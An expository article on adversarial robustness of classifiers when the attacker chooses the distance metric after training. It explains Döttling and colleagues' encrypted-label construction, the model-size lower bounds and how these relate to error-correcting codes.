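# Robust classification when the perturbation metric is chosen after training

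## What it means to choose the metric after training

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a label, such as the digit it shows. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make the classifier return a wrong label. Most research studies the narrower case where the attacker slightly changes an ordinary input. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, require that the changed image look similar to the original and that the classifier label it differently.

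Visual similarity has no precise definition, so researchers replace it with a metric and a perturbation budget. The metric gives the distance between any two inputs, and the budget is the largest distance that the attacker may move an input. The metric used to limit the attacker is called the target metric. A classifier is robust under the target metric if no change within the budget leads to a wrong label.

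In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a linear model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. Their metric was the maximum norm, under which the distance between two images is the largest change in any one pixel, and the budget was 0.25. The model's label depends on a weighted sum of the pixels, so the most damaging change within the budget moves every pixel by 0.25, up or down according to the sign of its weight. These hundreds of small changes all shift the sum in the same direction, by a total of 0.25 times the sum of the absolute weights. The error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, on images that people can still read.

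### Why the right metric is uncertain

A model that withstood every change of up to 0.25 per pixel could still fail when the attacker shifts the digit one pixel to the left. The shift turns pixels along the edges of the pen stroke from blank to ink. That is a change of 1, four times the limit, although a person would hardly notice the shift.

Raising the budget does not help. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned an image of a 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. The table compares that edit with the noise attack and a one-pixel shift, assuming the shift flips 49 pixels between blank and ink.

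| Change to the image | Maximum norm | Euclidean norm | Number of pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of 0.25 on every pixel | 0.25 | 7 | 784 |
| Shift that flips 49 pixels | 1 | 7 | 49 |
| Edit that turns the 3 into a 5 | at most 1 | at most 4.5 | 20 |

The edit is no larger than the shift under all three norms, so any budget large enough to allow the harmless shift also allows an edit that changes the true label. Locus Lab, a machine-learning research group, describes the same dilemma for changes in lighting, weather and viewing angle, where a small ball around an image misses many realistic changes and a ball large enough to include them all also includes unreasonable ones.

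*Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) starts from the observation that local pixel edits, small shifts and slight rotations can all escape a human observer, and that no single metric captures exactly these changes. Engstrom and colleagues, for example, measured shifts in pixels and rotations in degrees, allowing rotations of up to 30° and, for digits, shifts of up to 3 pixels. That measure does not account for local edits such as a retouched corner of the image.

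A metric learned from data might do better. The best-known candidate is LPIPS, which compares two images by the responses they produce inside a neural network. In the human study in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), LPIPS distance correlated well with how visible a change was. But LPIPS has the same weakness it is meant to fix, since *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) describes imperceptible changes that reverse a metric's ranking of which of two images is closer to a third. An earlier behavioural experiment, in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), found that none of several measures, including network-based ones, matched the point at which people just notice a difference.

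There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that anyone will write down the right metric. A distance is aligned with human labels if every image is closer to all images with its own label than to any image with another label. With such a distance, a classifier could store one labelled image per class, give each new image the label of the nearest stored one, and match human labels on every image. Constructing an aligned distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, as Tramèr and colleagues proved.

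Human perception may not limit the attacker. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) considers someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade an automatic copyright filter. The viewers want the attacker to succeed, so they tolerate obvious cropping or a re-filmed television screen. The attacker and the viewers decide which changes are acceptable, and the filter's designer finds out later.

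### Three orders of play

Suppose the defender knows only that the target metric d will come from a class M of admissible metrics. What the defender can achieve depends on who learns d and when, and the three games below differ only in this respect.

| Game | Moves in order | What the classifier has to work with |
|---|---|---|
| Known metric | announce d; train; perturb the input; classify | a model trained for d |
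| Late reveal | train; choose d; perturb the input; tell the classifier d; classify | a model trained for the whole class, and d |
| Hidden metric | train; probe the classifier; choose d; perturb the input; classify | a model trained for the whole class |

Gilmer and colleagues observe that if the attacker in an adversarial game must commit to a procedure before seeing the model, the procedure defines a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. The defender cannot do this in the late-reveal and hidden-metric games, because the attacker moves last and picks both the metric and the changed input.

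Most defences belong to the known-metric game. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, separate methods that use the set of permitted changes only during training from methods that also need it at test time. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label, also needs the set at test time because the permitted changes determine which noise to add. Dai (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, studies a setting closer to the hidden-metric game, in which a learner trains against one set of changes and then faces a larger, unknown set.

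A practical problem related to the late-reveal game fixes the metric and varies the budget. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained one network that takes the budget as a second input. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a standard network trained at the largest budget, 8/255, scored 84.07% on unaltered images and 43.10% under attack at that budget. The network with the extra input scored 93.85% and 45.16%. But on the harder Tiny-ImageNet, with a larger architecture, it scored 21.82% at the largest budget, against 39.61% for a network trained at that budget alone.

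In the known-metric game, the defender needs a robust classifier for each metric d in M, and the classifier can depend on d. The hidden-metric game has a stronger requirement, that a single classifier be robust under every d in M. Even if each metric has a robust classifier, there may be none that is robust under all of them. Engstrom and colleagues, for instance, found that robustness to pixel noise does not bring robustness to rotations and shifts. In the late-reveal game, which lies between these two, the learner must fix a single model for all of M, but the rule that turns the model and an input into a label may vary with d.

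For a fixed classifier, robustness to every metric is the same as robustness to whichever metric the attacker picks, since the attacker needs only one metric on which the classifier fails. The timing matters when the learner makes random choices, because a metric chosen after training can depend on the outcomes of those choices, unlike one fixed secretly beforehand.

### When no classifier can succeed

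For some classes of metrics, no classifier can be robust in the hidden-metric game, however large it is. Suppose a class 0 input lies at (0, 0) in the plane and a class 1 input lies at (1, 1). Under metric A, each unit of horizontal movement adds 0.5 to the distance and each unit of vertical movement adds 10. Metric B swaps these two values. The attacker must keep the total distance below 1.

Under metric A, the attacker can move a point sideways but can barely raise or lower it, so a classifier that uses only the vertical position is always right. Under metric B, a classifier that uses only the horizontal position is always right. Now suppose a classifier must label the input (1, 0) without knowing the metric. The input could be a class 0 point moved by a perturbation of size 0.5 under A, or a class 1 point moved by a perturbation of the same size under B, so any label the classifier gives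 is wrong under one of the two metrics.

Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021) give the general argument in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*. Let N(x) be the set of inputs that the attacker can reach from x. The argument uses a graph whose points are the possible inputs, with an edge between two inputs of opposite classes whenever their reachable sets overlap. Suppose that z lies in both N(u) and N(v), with u in class 0 and v in class 1. The probabilities that a classifier assigns to the two labels at z add up to 1, so its guaranteed chances of being right on u and on v add up to at most 1. This bound holds for any classifier, because the argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works.

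To apply this to an uncertain metric, let N(x) contain everything that the attacker can reach from x under any metric in M. The compatibility condition is then that no input is reachable from both classes, whether under the same metric in M or two different ones. If the condition fails, no classifier of any size is right on all inputs under all metrics, although conflicts among very rare inputs reduce accuracy only slightly. If it holds, a robust rule exists as a mathematical function that gives each input the class from which it is reachable, but nothing so far limits how much information it takes to write that function down.

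The known-metric and late-reveal games require only that no metric produces a conflict on its own, which is weaker than the compatibility condition. The plane example meets this weaker requirement but fails the compatibility condition. A class of image metrics fails both if one of its metrics permits Tramèr's 20-pixel edit and the edited image could also occur as a genuine 5. That metric alone then produces a conflict, so even the known-metric game is lost.

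### Learner, model and classifier

Döttling and colleagues use the framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a standard mathematical account of learning from samples, to study how much information a robust rule needs. The learner is an algorithm that receives labelled samples and outputs a model h, which is a string of bits. The classifier is a second algorithm that receives h and a new input and returns a label. The classifier receives the results of training only through h, and the model size is the number of bits in h.

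With two equally likely classes, random guessing is right half the time, so a natural score is the advantage, defined as the probability of a correct label minus ½. A learner and classifier (ε, δ)-PAC-learn a problem if the advantage exceeds ε with probability greater than 1 − δ over the training samples and the learner's random choices. Textbooks usually use ε for the permitted error, but here it is a lower bound on the advantage, so an ε of 0.1 means accuracy above 60%. The learner, classifier and attacker must all be efficient, meaning that they run in time polynomial in the security parameter λ, which sets the strength of any cryptography in the problem.

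This setting has two grades of robustness. Strong robustness requires the classifier to keep an advantage of at least ε on perturbed inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ, against every efficient attacker who stays within the budget. The attacker may submit trial inputs to the classifier and see the labels, and only has to lower the accuracy far enough to win.

Weak robustness sets the attacker a harder task. The classifier must first perform well on ordinary inputs. Then, for each class b and every efficient attacker 𝒜, the following must hold, except with some small probability over training:

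| Pr[ genuine input of class b gets label b ] − Pr[ input of class 1 − b, altered by 𝒜, gets label b ] | > γ

To break weak robustness, an attacker must make altered inputs of one class get the other class's label about as often as genuine members of that other class do. Consider a classifier that labels 95% of genuine class-1 inputs correctly and abstains (gives no label) on every altered input. It is not strongly robust, because altered inputs never get their correct label, but it is weakly robust, because altered class-0 inputs never get label 1. The gap between the rates at which genuine class-1 inputs and altered class-0 inputs get label 1 is therefore 0.95, and likewise with the classes exchanged.

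Strong robustness implies weak robustness. If an attacker alters only inputs of class 1 − b and the advantage stays at ε or more, the success rates on the two classes add up to at least 1 + 2ε. The altered inputs get label b at most one minus the success rate on them, so the gap between how often class b inputs and altered inputs get label b is at least 2ε. A proof that weak robustness cannot be achieved therefore rules out more than the same proof about strong robustness would.

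### Why the model must be small

So far the learner may output a model of any size, which makes the late-reveal game trivial. Suppose that some learner L can produce a robust model whenever it is given the target metric. Another learner can then just copy its training samples into h. When the classifier is given the metric d, it runs L on the stored samples for d and labels the input with the resulting model. Döttling and colleagues point out that this arrangement is robust under every metric in the class. Requiring efficiency does not exclude it, because if L runs in polynomial time, so does a classifier that runs L afresh for each input.

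A learner that stores all its training data postpones training until the metric is known. In the hidden-metric game the classifier never learns the metric, and in the plane example no amount of stored data determines how it should classify (1, 0). Where the compatibility condition holds, however, a model of unlimited size can store whatever information the common rule requires, so the interesting question is again how small the model can be. Döttling and colleagues therefore require h to be much smaller than the training data. They argue that practitioners want compact models anyway, and that a learner that only copies its data has not condensed it.

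Under mild cryptographic assumptions, there is a classification problem with n features, each of which hides the label behind a secret key of ℓ bits. If the learner knows the metric, a model of roughly ℓ bits is strongly robust, while a model of n·ℓ bits is strongly robust under every admissible metric. For this problem, an attacker who picks the metric after training can defeat even the weak robustness of any efficient classifier whose model is smaller than about half of n·ℓ bits.

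## A classification problem built from encrypted labels

Döttling and colleagues used encryption to give their classification problem two main properties. Each feature of an input is enough to determine the label, so a classifier can ignore the features that the attacker controls. But reading even one feature requires a large amount of stored information, so a small model can read only a few of them.

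### Three encrypted copies of the label

An encryption scheme turns a message into a ciphertext, which only someone with the right key can turn back into the message. The toy version of the problem has three secret keys, k₁, k₂ and k₃. A sample of class b, where b is 0 or 1, consists of three ciphertexts:

x = ( Enc(k₁, b), Enc(k₂, b), Enc(k₃, b) )

These ciphertexts are the features of the sample, and all three hide the same bit. Because encryption uses fresh randomness each time, two samples of the same class look different. Without a key, no efficient algorithm can tell samples of class 0 from samples of class 1.

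We assume for now that the learner receives all three keys. A model that contains only k₁ can classify ordinary samples perfectly by decrypting the first ciphertext and returning the result.

Now suppose that the attacker may replace one ciphertext, and that the target metric determines which one. If the learner knows in advance that only the third ciphertext is at risk, a model containing k₁ is still always right. If the learner doesn't know which ciphertext is at risk, and the model has room for only one key, the attacker can find out which key the model contains and then pick a metric that exposes the matching ciphertext. With three features, the attacker can easily tell which key it is by replacing one ciphertext at a time and checking whether the label changes. The attacker then replaces the exposed ciphertext with an encryption of 1 − b, and the classifier returns the wrong label every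 time.

A model with all three keys would withstand this attack by taking a majority vote over the decrypted bits. So even the toy version separates the case where the metric is known before training from the case where it is chosen afterward, provided the keys are long enough to make storing three of them burdensome.

### Metrics that protect some features

The Hamming distance between two inputs is the number of features in which they differ. A weighted Hamming metric gives each feature i a positive weight wᵢ and adds up the weights of the features that differ:

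Δ_w(x, z) = Σᵢ wᵢ · [xᵢ ≠ zᵢ]

The bracket equals 1 if the two features differ and 0 if they agree. The resulting distance is a metric. It satisfies the triangle inequality because wherever x and z differ, any third input y must differ from at least one of them.

Unlike distances under the maximum and Euclidean norms, a weighted Hamming distance depends only on which features change. An attacker who is allowed to change a feature can therefore replace it with any value.

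Döttling and colleagues use only two weights. Let T be a set of t features. Each feature in T has weight 1 and each of the other u = n − t features has weight 1/n, which defines a metric Δ_T. The attacker must keep the distance strictly below a budget of 1. Changing even one feature in T gives a distance of at least 1, so the attacker can't change any of them. Changing every feature outside T gives a distance of u/n = 1 − t/n, which is below 1, so the attacker can change those features freely. In the toy version with T = {1, 2}, replacing the third ciphertext gives a distance of 1/3, while replacing the first gives a distance of 1.

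The admissible metrics are all the Δ_T for which T has exactly t members, where t is greater than n/2. The defender knows t in advance but not T. For example, with n = 10 and t = 6, there are 210 admissible metrics.

Because t must exceed n/2, the problem satisfies the compatibility condition, which means no input is reachable from both classes. Any two sets T and T′ that each contain more than half of the features share at least one feature. If a class 0 sample is altered under Δ_T and a class 1 sample under Δ_T′, that shared feature stays unchanged in both. It encrypts 0 in the first and 1 in the second, so the two altered samples can't be the same input.

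If t were n/2 or less, the attacker could choose T and T′ with no feature in common. An input whose features in T encrypt 0 and whose features in T′ encrypt 1 would then be reachable from both classes, like the point (1, 0) in the plane example. With t above n/2, any difficulty the unknown metric causes must come from limits on storage or computing time.

### The full problem

The full version has n features instead of three, and it uses public-key encryption. In a public-key scheme, anyone with the public key pk can encrypt, but decryption takes a separate secret key sk. A sample of class b is

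x = ( Enc(pk₁, b), Enc(pk₂, b), …, Enc(pkₙ, b) )

Each secret key is a feature key of about ℓ bits, where ℓ is much larger than n and the security parameter λ. The public keys and ciphertexts are short, and their lengths depend on λ but not on ℓ.

The switch to public keys is meant to help the attacker, who has to produce many fresh samples to probe a classifier, including samples in which some ciphertexts encrypt the wrong bit. This takes only n short public keys, whereas private-key encryption would require all n of the long keys.

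Döttling and colleagues suggest n ≈ 10⁴, λ = 10³ and ℓ = 10¹⁰ as example values. A sample then has about n·λ = 10⁷ bits, or 1.25 megabytes, comparable to a photograph. A single feature key takes up 1.25 gigabytes.

### Why ordinary encryption is not enough

The standard security requirement for public-key encryption is that no efficient algorithm, given the public key, can tell an encryption of 0 from an encryption of 1 noticeably better than by guessing. This requirement covers only algorithms with no information about the secret key, but the learner in this problem has every secret key and can write any function of them into the model h.

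A scheme can therefore meet the standard requirement and still be useless here. Suppose an ordinary scheme has 1,000-bit secret keys, and each key is lengthened with 10¹⁰ random bits that decryption ignores. The new scheme is as secure as the old one, but the learner can drop the padding and store all 10⁴ working keys in 10⁷ bits, a thousandth of the length of one padded key. Other schemes might have subtler shortcuts, such as a short digest of the key that still allows decryption, or a fragment that gives the right bit 60% of the time. The problem needs a scheme that rules out all such shortcuts.

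Cryptographers had already studied what someone can do with limited stored information about a long secret. In the bounded-storage model, which Maurer proposed in 1990, a source broadcasts a random string too long for an eavesdropper to store. The two honest parties use a short shared key to choose which few bits of the string to read, and they combine those bits into a much longer key.

Dziembowski and Maurer (2004), in *Optimal Randomizer Efficiency in the Bounded-Storage Model*, give an example in which the eavesdropper can store 10¹⁵ bits and the source broadcasts 10¹¹ bits per second for about a day and a half. The honest parties start with a shared key of 6,000 bits and read only one in every 10,000 bits of the broadcast to obtain a key of 10¹⁰ bits, about which the eavesdropper has essentially no information. The proof relies only on the storage limit, so the eavesdropper's computing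 power can be unlimited.

Maurer's original proof applied to an eavesdropper who keeps a limited number of the string's bits. An eavesdropper could instead process the whole string and keep a summary. Cachin and Maurer, in *Unconditional Security Against Memory-Bounded Adversaries*, allowed for this, but their scheme left a small yet non-negligible chance, such as 0.0001, that the eavesdropper learns something useful. Dziembowski and Maurer removed this weakness when the honest parties start with a short key.

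The learner resembles the eavesdropper who keeps a summary, because it sees all the keys and then writes a limited number of bits into h. The storage limit here applies to the defender, whereas in the bounded-storage model it applies to the adversary. The classification problem also relies on limits on computing power, which the bounded-storage model does not require.

### Big-key encryption and key-knowledge security

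Döttling and colleagues use a form of big-key encryption, which cryptographers developed to defend against malware that steals secret keys. Champion, Waters and Wu (2025), in *Adaptively-Secure Big-Key Identity-Based Encryption*, describe the aim as making secrets so large that an attacker cannot copy them out of a system undetected.

In that application, speed matters as well as size. *IBE with Incompressible Master Secret and Small Identity Secrets* (2022) describes typical systems in which each decryption reads only a small part of the key. The classification problem needs short public keys, short ciphertexts and a guarantee that partial information about a secret key is useless. Decryption can read the whole key, since a classifier may read its whole model.

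Döttling and colleagues call this guarantee key-knowledge security. They define it through an experiment with two efficient algorithms, a leaker and a distinguisher:

1. The key generator produces a public key pk and a secret key sk.
2. The leaker receives both keys and writes a hint, which may have any length.
3. The distinguisher receives the hint, pk and an encryption of a random bit, and guesses the bit.

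The scheme is key-knowledge secure if there is an efficient extractor that can compute all of sk from the hint and the distinguisher's program, except with small probability, whenever the distinguisher's advantage over random guessing exceeds ε. The extractor's running time may grow polynomially with 1/ε, so extraction can take longer when the distinguisher is only slightly better than guessing.

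In the classification problem, the learner is the leaker, the model is the hint and the classifier is the distinguisher. If a classifier gets any noticeable benefit from feature i, its model must contain enough information to recover the whole of skᵢ, and the attack on small models depends on this.

The definition allows a hint of any length, but a counting argument shows that a hint that is too short is practically useless. Suppose the hint and the public key together are s bits shorter than the ℓ random bits in the secret key. They can then take at most 2^(ℓ−s) values, and the extractor outputs one candidate key for each, so it can be right for at most a fraction 2^(−s) of the possible secret keys. If the shortfall is 100 bits, the extractor succeeds for at most one key in 2¹⁰⁰. A distinguisher with a noticeable advantage would make the extractor succeed far more often, so no such distinguisher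 exists. A model that contains only half of one feature key is therefore practically no better at reading that feature than an empty model.

### Building the scheme from a hash function

The construction starts with a hash function H that compresses ℓ bits to λ bits. H must be collision-resistant, meaning no efficient algorithm can find two different inputs with the same output, although many such pairs exist. The key generator picks a random ℓ-bit string r, the main part of the secret key, and publishes y = H(r).

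The remaining step is to encrypt a bit so that decryption requires a string that hashes to y. Conditional disclosure of secrets (CDS) does something similar. In this two-message protocol, a sender releases a secret to a receiver only if some statement is true, and an honest receiver uses a proof of the statement, called a witness, to read the secret. Here the statement is "some string hashes to y" and the witness is r.

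In ordinary CDS the messages grow with the length of the witness, which would make the ciphertexts as long as the keys. Döttling, Garg and colleagues built a laconic version in which both messages stay short however long the witness is (*Laconic Conditional Disclosure of Secrets and Applications*, 2022, first presented in 2019). In the encryption scheme, the receiver's message becomes part of the public key and the sender's message is the ciphertext.

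The basic guarantee of CDS is that the receiver learns nothing if the statement is false. Here the statement is always true, because r and a vast number of other strings hash to y, so that guarantee doesn't help. The scheme needs the stronger property that anyone who can read the secret must have a witness, meaning that an extractor can compute one from their program and stored data.

Key-knowledge security follows from this property and the collision resistance of H. If a distinguisher can tell encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1, the extractor produces a string r′ that hashes to y. If r′ were different from r, the two strings would form a collision. An efficient algorithm could find such collisions by picking r, generating the public key, running the leaker to get a hint and applying the extractor. Since H is collision-resistant, r′ = r except with negligible probability, so the extractor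 recovers the secret key.

### Recovering a long string from a short digest

Surprisingly, an ℓ-bit string can be extracted even though the public value is far too short to determine it. Laconic CDS builds this extraction from laconic oblivious transfer, whose simplest version works in a group, a set of elements that can be multiplied and divided. The public parameters are random group elements g₁, …, g_m. The receiver has a string D of m bits and publishes a digest d of D, which is the product of the gᵢ for which the i-th bit of D is 1.

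To send a message that depends on the bit at position L, the sender picks a random exponent a, publishes gᵢᵃ for every i except L, and computes two keys:

K₀ = dᵃ and K₁ = dᵃ / g_Lᵃ

The receiver can compute exactly one of the two keys. For D = 101, the digest is d = g₁g₃. At position 2, where the bit is 0, the receiver multiplies the published values g₁ᵃ and g₃ᵃ to get dᵃ, which is K₀. At position 1, where the bit is 1, g₁ᵃ is missing, but g₃ᵃ alone equals dᵃ/g₁ᵃ, which is K₁. Someone with both keys could divide K₀ by K₁ to get g_Lᵃ, the one value the sender withheld. Computing it would solve the computational Diffie–Hellman problem of finding g^(ab) from g, gᵃ and gᵇ. The Diffie–Hellman assumption is that no efficient algorithm can do this.

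This gives the extractor a test for each bit. The sender strengthens the keys so that a cheating receiver can't read parts of both messages, then locks one message under K₀ and another under K₁. The extractor replaces the first message with random bits and checks whether the distinguisher's output changes, then does the same with the second. Only one of these replacements can change the output. The bit is 0 if it is the first and 1 if it is the second. The extractor recovers the whole string by running the distinguisher many times at every position. The short digest doesn't prevent this, because the information comes from the distinguisher and its hint.

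Two further steps lead to laconic CDS. A tree of digests shrinks the public value to a length independent of m. The receiver also encodes the witness so that checking a few random positions almost always exposes an invalid one. The sender then puts the secret in a small encrypted program that runs this check and releases the secret if it passes.

A second version replaces the Diffie–Hellman assumption with learning with errors. The new assumption is that no efficient algorithm can tell random numbers from the products of a secret vector with many random public vectors, when each product has a small random error added. The theorem on model size needs only one of the two assumptions, plus a collision-resistant hash function.

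Neither assumption has been proven, and recent work has raised doubts about the cryptography related to both. Quantum computers could solve Diffie–Hellman problems in polynomial time. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some deployed cryptography while testing unreleased models, but they did not name the algorithms. Experts in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* saw a growing risk to 256-bit elliptic curves, a common setting for Diffie–Hellman.

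The weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, several of which rely on problems related to learning with errors. A separate result from Anthropic, quoted by thezvi in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, speeds up quantum attacks on some of these problems, but only at key sizes much larger than those in use. The theorem concerns growth as λ increases, so an attack on one fixed key size would not refute it. A polynomial-time algorithm for learning with errors would break the version of the construction that relies on that problem.

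### Learning the keys from samples

So far the learner has received the feature keys directly. In PAC learning it gets only labelled samples, and labelled ciphertexts don't help it find the secret keys, since anyone with the public keys can produce such ciphertexts. Döttling and colleagues therefore attach a small piece of information about the keys to every sample.

They write all the keys as one long string and cut it into m blocks of λ bits. Each block stands for an element of a finite field, a finite number system in which addition, subtraction, multiplication and division all work. The blocks s₁, …, s_m become the coefficients of a polynomial:

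f(X) = s₁ + s₂X + s₃X² + … + s_m X^(m−1)

Each sample consists of the n ciphertexts, a random field element z and the value f(z). A polynomial with m coefficients is determined by its values at m different points, so a learner with m samples can solve for the coefficients and read off every key.

For example, in arithmetic modulo 7, a key string with the two blocks 3 and 5 gives f(X) = 3 + 5X. A sample with z = 1 contains f(1) = 1, and a sample with z = 2 contains f(2) = 6. The difference between the two values, 6 − 1 = 5, is the second block. Subtracting 5 from f(1) gives the first block, 1 − 5 = −4, which is 3 modulo 7.

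The method fails if the samples contain too few distinct values of z, but with 2^λ field elements a repeat is extremely unlikely. The extra information adds 2λ bits to each sample, or 2,000 bits in the example with samples of 10⁷ bits.

The n keys have about 10¹⁴ bits in total, so the learner needs around 10¹¹ samples to recover them. Recovering only one key with this method takes just as many samples, because every value f(z) combines all the coefficients. Knowing the target metric therefore reduces the required model size but not the required amount of training data.

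To prove that small models fail, Döttling and colleagues return to the simpler setting in which the learner receives the keys directly. This makes the result stronger, because a learner with all the keys can generate as many samples as it likes, so it can do anything that a learner with only samples can do.

### A small classifier for a known metric

Suppose now that the learner knows the target metric Δ_T before training. Once it has the feature keys, it picks any protected feature i* in T and outputs the model

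h = ( i*, sk_{i*} )

Given an input, the classifier decrypts feature i* with this key, returns the resulting bit and ignores the other n − 1 features.

This classifier is strongly robust because any altered version x̃ of a sample x of class b with Δ_T(x, x̃) < 1 must agree with x in feature i*. That feature has weight 1, so changing it would make the distance at least 1. Feature i* of x̃ is therefore still the original encryption of b, and decrypting it returns b. The classifier is right on every such altered input, which gives it the largest possible advantage of ½.

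The label would still be right even if the attacker had unlimited computing power and all n secret keys, because the proof requires only that an untouched ciphertext decrypts correctly. The cryptographic assumptions restrict the defender, who must not be able to compress the keys.

The model needs ℓ bits for the key and about log₂ n bits for the index i*, for a total of about ℓ + log₂ n bits. For n = 10⁴, the index takes 14 bits, which is negligible next to a key of 10¹⁰ bits. In the hash-based construction, the stored key also includes the public key and a short random seed, whose combined length depends on λ but not on ℓ.

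The same model fails if the attacker picks the metric after training. The attacker can choose a T that leaves out i*, even though a random T would contain i* with probability t/n, which is more than half. Replacing feature i* with an encryption of 1 − b then moves the input a distance of only 1/n, and the classifier is wrong on every altered input. It would be wrong even in the late-reveal game, because the classifier would learn T at test time but still have no key for any feature in T.

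## Majority voting over all features, and what it costs

The one-key classifier fails because the attacker can pick a metric that exposes the only feature it reads. Döttling and colleagues avoid this with a model that contains all n feature keys:

h = ( sk₁, sk₂, …, skₙ )

Given an input, the classifier decrypts every feature and returns the bit that appears more often. This majority vote is robust under every admissible metric, even though the classifier is not given the attacker's choice. But the model has n·ℓ bits instead of about ℓ.

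### Why the vote is always right

In the toy problem, a sample of class 0 has three ciphertexts that each decrypt to 0. The attacker may replace any one of them, which can change its bit to 1. The other two bits are still 0, so the majority vote returns 0.

In general, let x be a sample of class b, and let x̃ be an altered version with Δ_T(x, x̃) < 1. As in the proof for the one-key classifier, x̃ must agree with x on every feature in T, so these t features still decrypt to b. The other u = n − t features can decrypt to anything. In the worst case they all decrypt to 1 − b, which gives t votes for b and u against. Since t > n/2, b still wins. For example, with n = 10 and t = 6, the closest possible vote is 6 to 4.

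The argument works for every set T of size t, so the attacker gains nothing by picking T after training. Probing the classifier or knowing all the secret keys doesn't help either. The classifier is right on every permitted input, so it is strongly robust with the largest possible advantage, ½.

### Why more than half of the features must be protected

Suppose instead that n = 4 and t = 2, and consider an input whose ciphertexts decrypt to 0, 0, 1, 1. The attacker could have replaced the last two features of a class 0 sample or the first two features of a class 1 sample. The vote is tied, and Döttling and colleagues' classifier returns 0 in a tie, which is wrong if the sample came from class 1. A rule that returned 1 would be wrong if it came from class 0.

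No other classifier of any size can do better. The table shows where this half-altered sample and its mirror image come from under two metrics.

| Decrypted bits | True class if T = {1, 2} | True class if T = {3, 4} |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

Any label that is right under one metric is wrong under the other. If the attacker turns every sample into one of these two forms, the classifier's accuracies under T = {1, 2} and T = {3, 4} sum to 100%, even if it labels at random. The attacker can therefore pick a metric under which accuracy is at most 50%, which is no better than guessing.

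The same attack works whenever t is at most n/2, since two protected sets can then be disjoint. Any features outside both sets can be encryptions of 0. The attack fails in the late-reveal game because a classifier that knows T can read a protected feature and ignore the rest.

### How many keys are enough

If the attacker can change only a few features, a model with all n keys is larger than necessary. The smallest number of keys for each game follows from Döttling and colleagues' definitions, though they do not work it out.

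| What the classifier has to do | Keys needed | How it uses them |
|---|---|---|
| Answer when the metric is known in training | 1 | reads one protected feature |
| Answer when it learns the metric only at test time | u + 1 | reads any protected feature for which it has a key |
| Answer or abstain when it never learns the metric | u + 1 | answers only if all the decrypted bits agree |
| Always answer when it never learns the metric | 2u + 1 | takes a majority vote |

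Under any admissible metric, exactly u features are unprotected, so a model with u + 1 keys must have a key for at least one protected feature. In the late-reveal game, the classifier can identify a protected feature that it has a key for and return its bit. In the hidden-metric game it can't, but it can decrypt all u + 1 features and abstain if their bits disagree. A protected feature always decrypts to the correct bit, so the bits can never all be wrong. This classifier labels every ordinary sample correctly and never gives an altered sample the wrong label, so it is weakly robust.

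Both classifiers fail if they have only u keys. The attacker can choose a metric that leaves all u readable features unprotected, then replace those features with encryptions of 1 − b. The result looks like an ordinary sample of the opposite class to a classifier with no other keys, so it could not abstain on such inputs without also abstaining on ordinary samples.

A classifier that must always answer without knowing the metric needs more keys. With 2u + 1 keys, at most u of the readable features are altered, so at least u + 1 are intact and the majority vote is correct. 2u + 1 never exceeds n, because t > n/2 means u is at most (n − 1)/2.

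To see why 2u keys are too few, split the readable features into two halves, A and B, with u features each. The attacker can choose a metric that exposes exactly A or one that exposes exactly B. Suppose the attacker does one of the following:

- expose A and replace its features in a class 0 sample with encryptions of 1;
- expose B and replace its features in a class 1 sample with encryptions of 0.

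Either way, the features in A decrypt to 1 and those in B decrypt to 0. The features outside A and B still encrypt the true class, but the classifier has no keys for them. Each label is therefore about as likely for one input as for the other, although their true classes differ. Swapping the two classes gives a second such pair. As with the half-altered sample, the accuracies under the two metrics then sum to about 100%, so at least one of them is at most about 50%.

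This argument covers only classifiers that store whole keys, but a model could also store some other function of the keys. Döttling and colleagues' lower bound applies to all models, but it rules out only those smaller than about u keys, so a model between u and 2u keys in size might still be possible.

### Detecting errors and correcting them

The same numbers appear in the theory of error-correcting codes. A repetition code sends one bit m times, so its only valid messages are m zeros and m ones. With m = u + 1 copies, the receiver can detect up to u errors, because u errors can't turn one valid message into the other. Correcting u errors by majority vote takes 2u + 1 copies. An unaltered sample in the classification problem is a repetition code in encrypted form. Redundancy in a code requires transmitting more symbols, whereas here it requires storing more keys.

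Hamming's *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (1950) gives the general rule in terms of the smallest number of positions in which two valid messages differ. If this distance is 5, a code can correct two errors or detect four. Likewise, five feature keys are enough when u = 2 if the classifier always answers, and when u = 4 if it can abstain.

The late-reveal game corresponds to erasures, where the receiver knows which symbols are missing. One surviving copy is enough, so u + 1 copies can withstand u erasures.

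Longer messages can be encoded more efficiently than by repetition. Hamming's best-known code protects four bits against a single error with seven positions, while repeating each bit three times would take twelve. Such codes don't help the classifier, because the label is only one bit. Two codewords of length m can differ in at most m positions, and those of the repetition code already differ in all m.

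Hamming's motivation also shows the drawback of abstaining. Two relay computers that Bell Telephone Laboratories built for the Aberdeen Proving Grounds had 8,900 relays between them, and in the early period about two or three relays failed each day. The machines could detect these failures, but when they ran unattended at night and on weekends, a detected failure often halted the computation.

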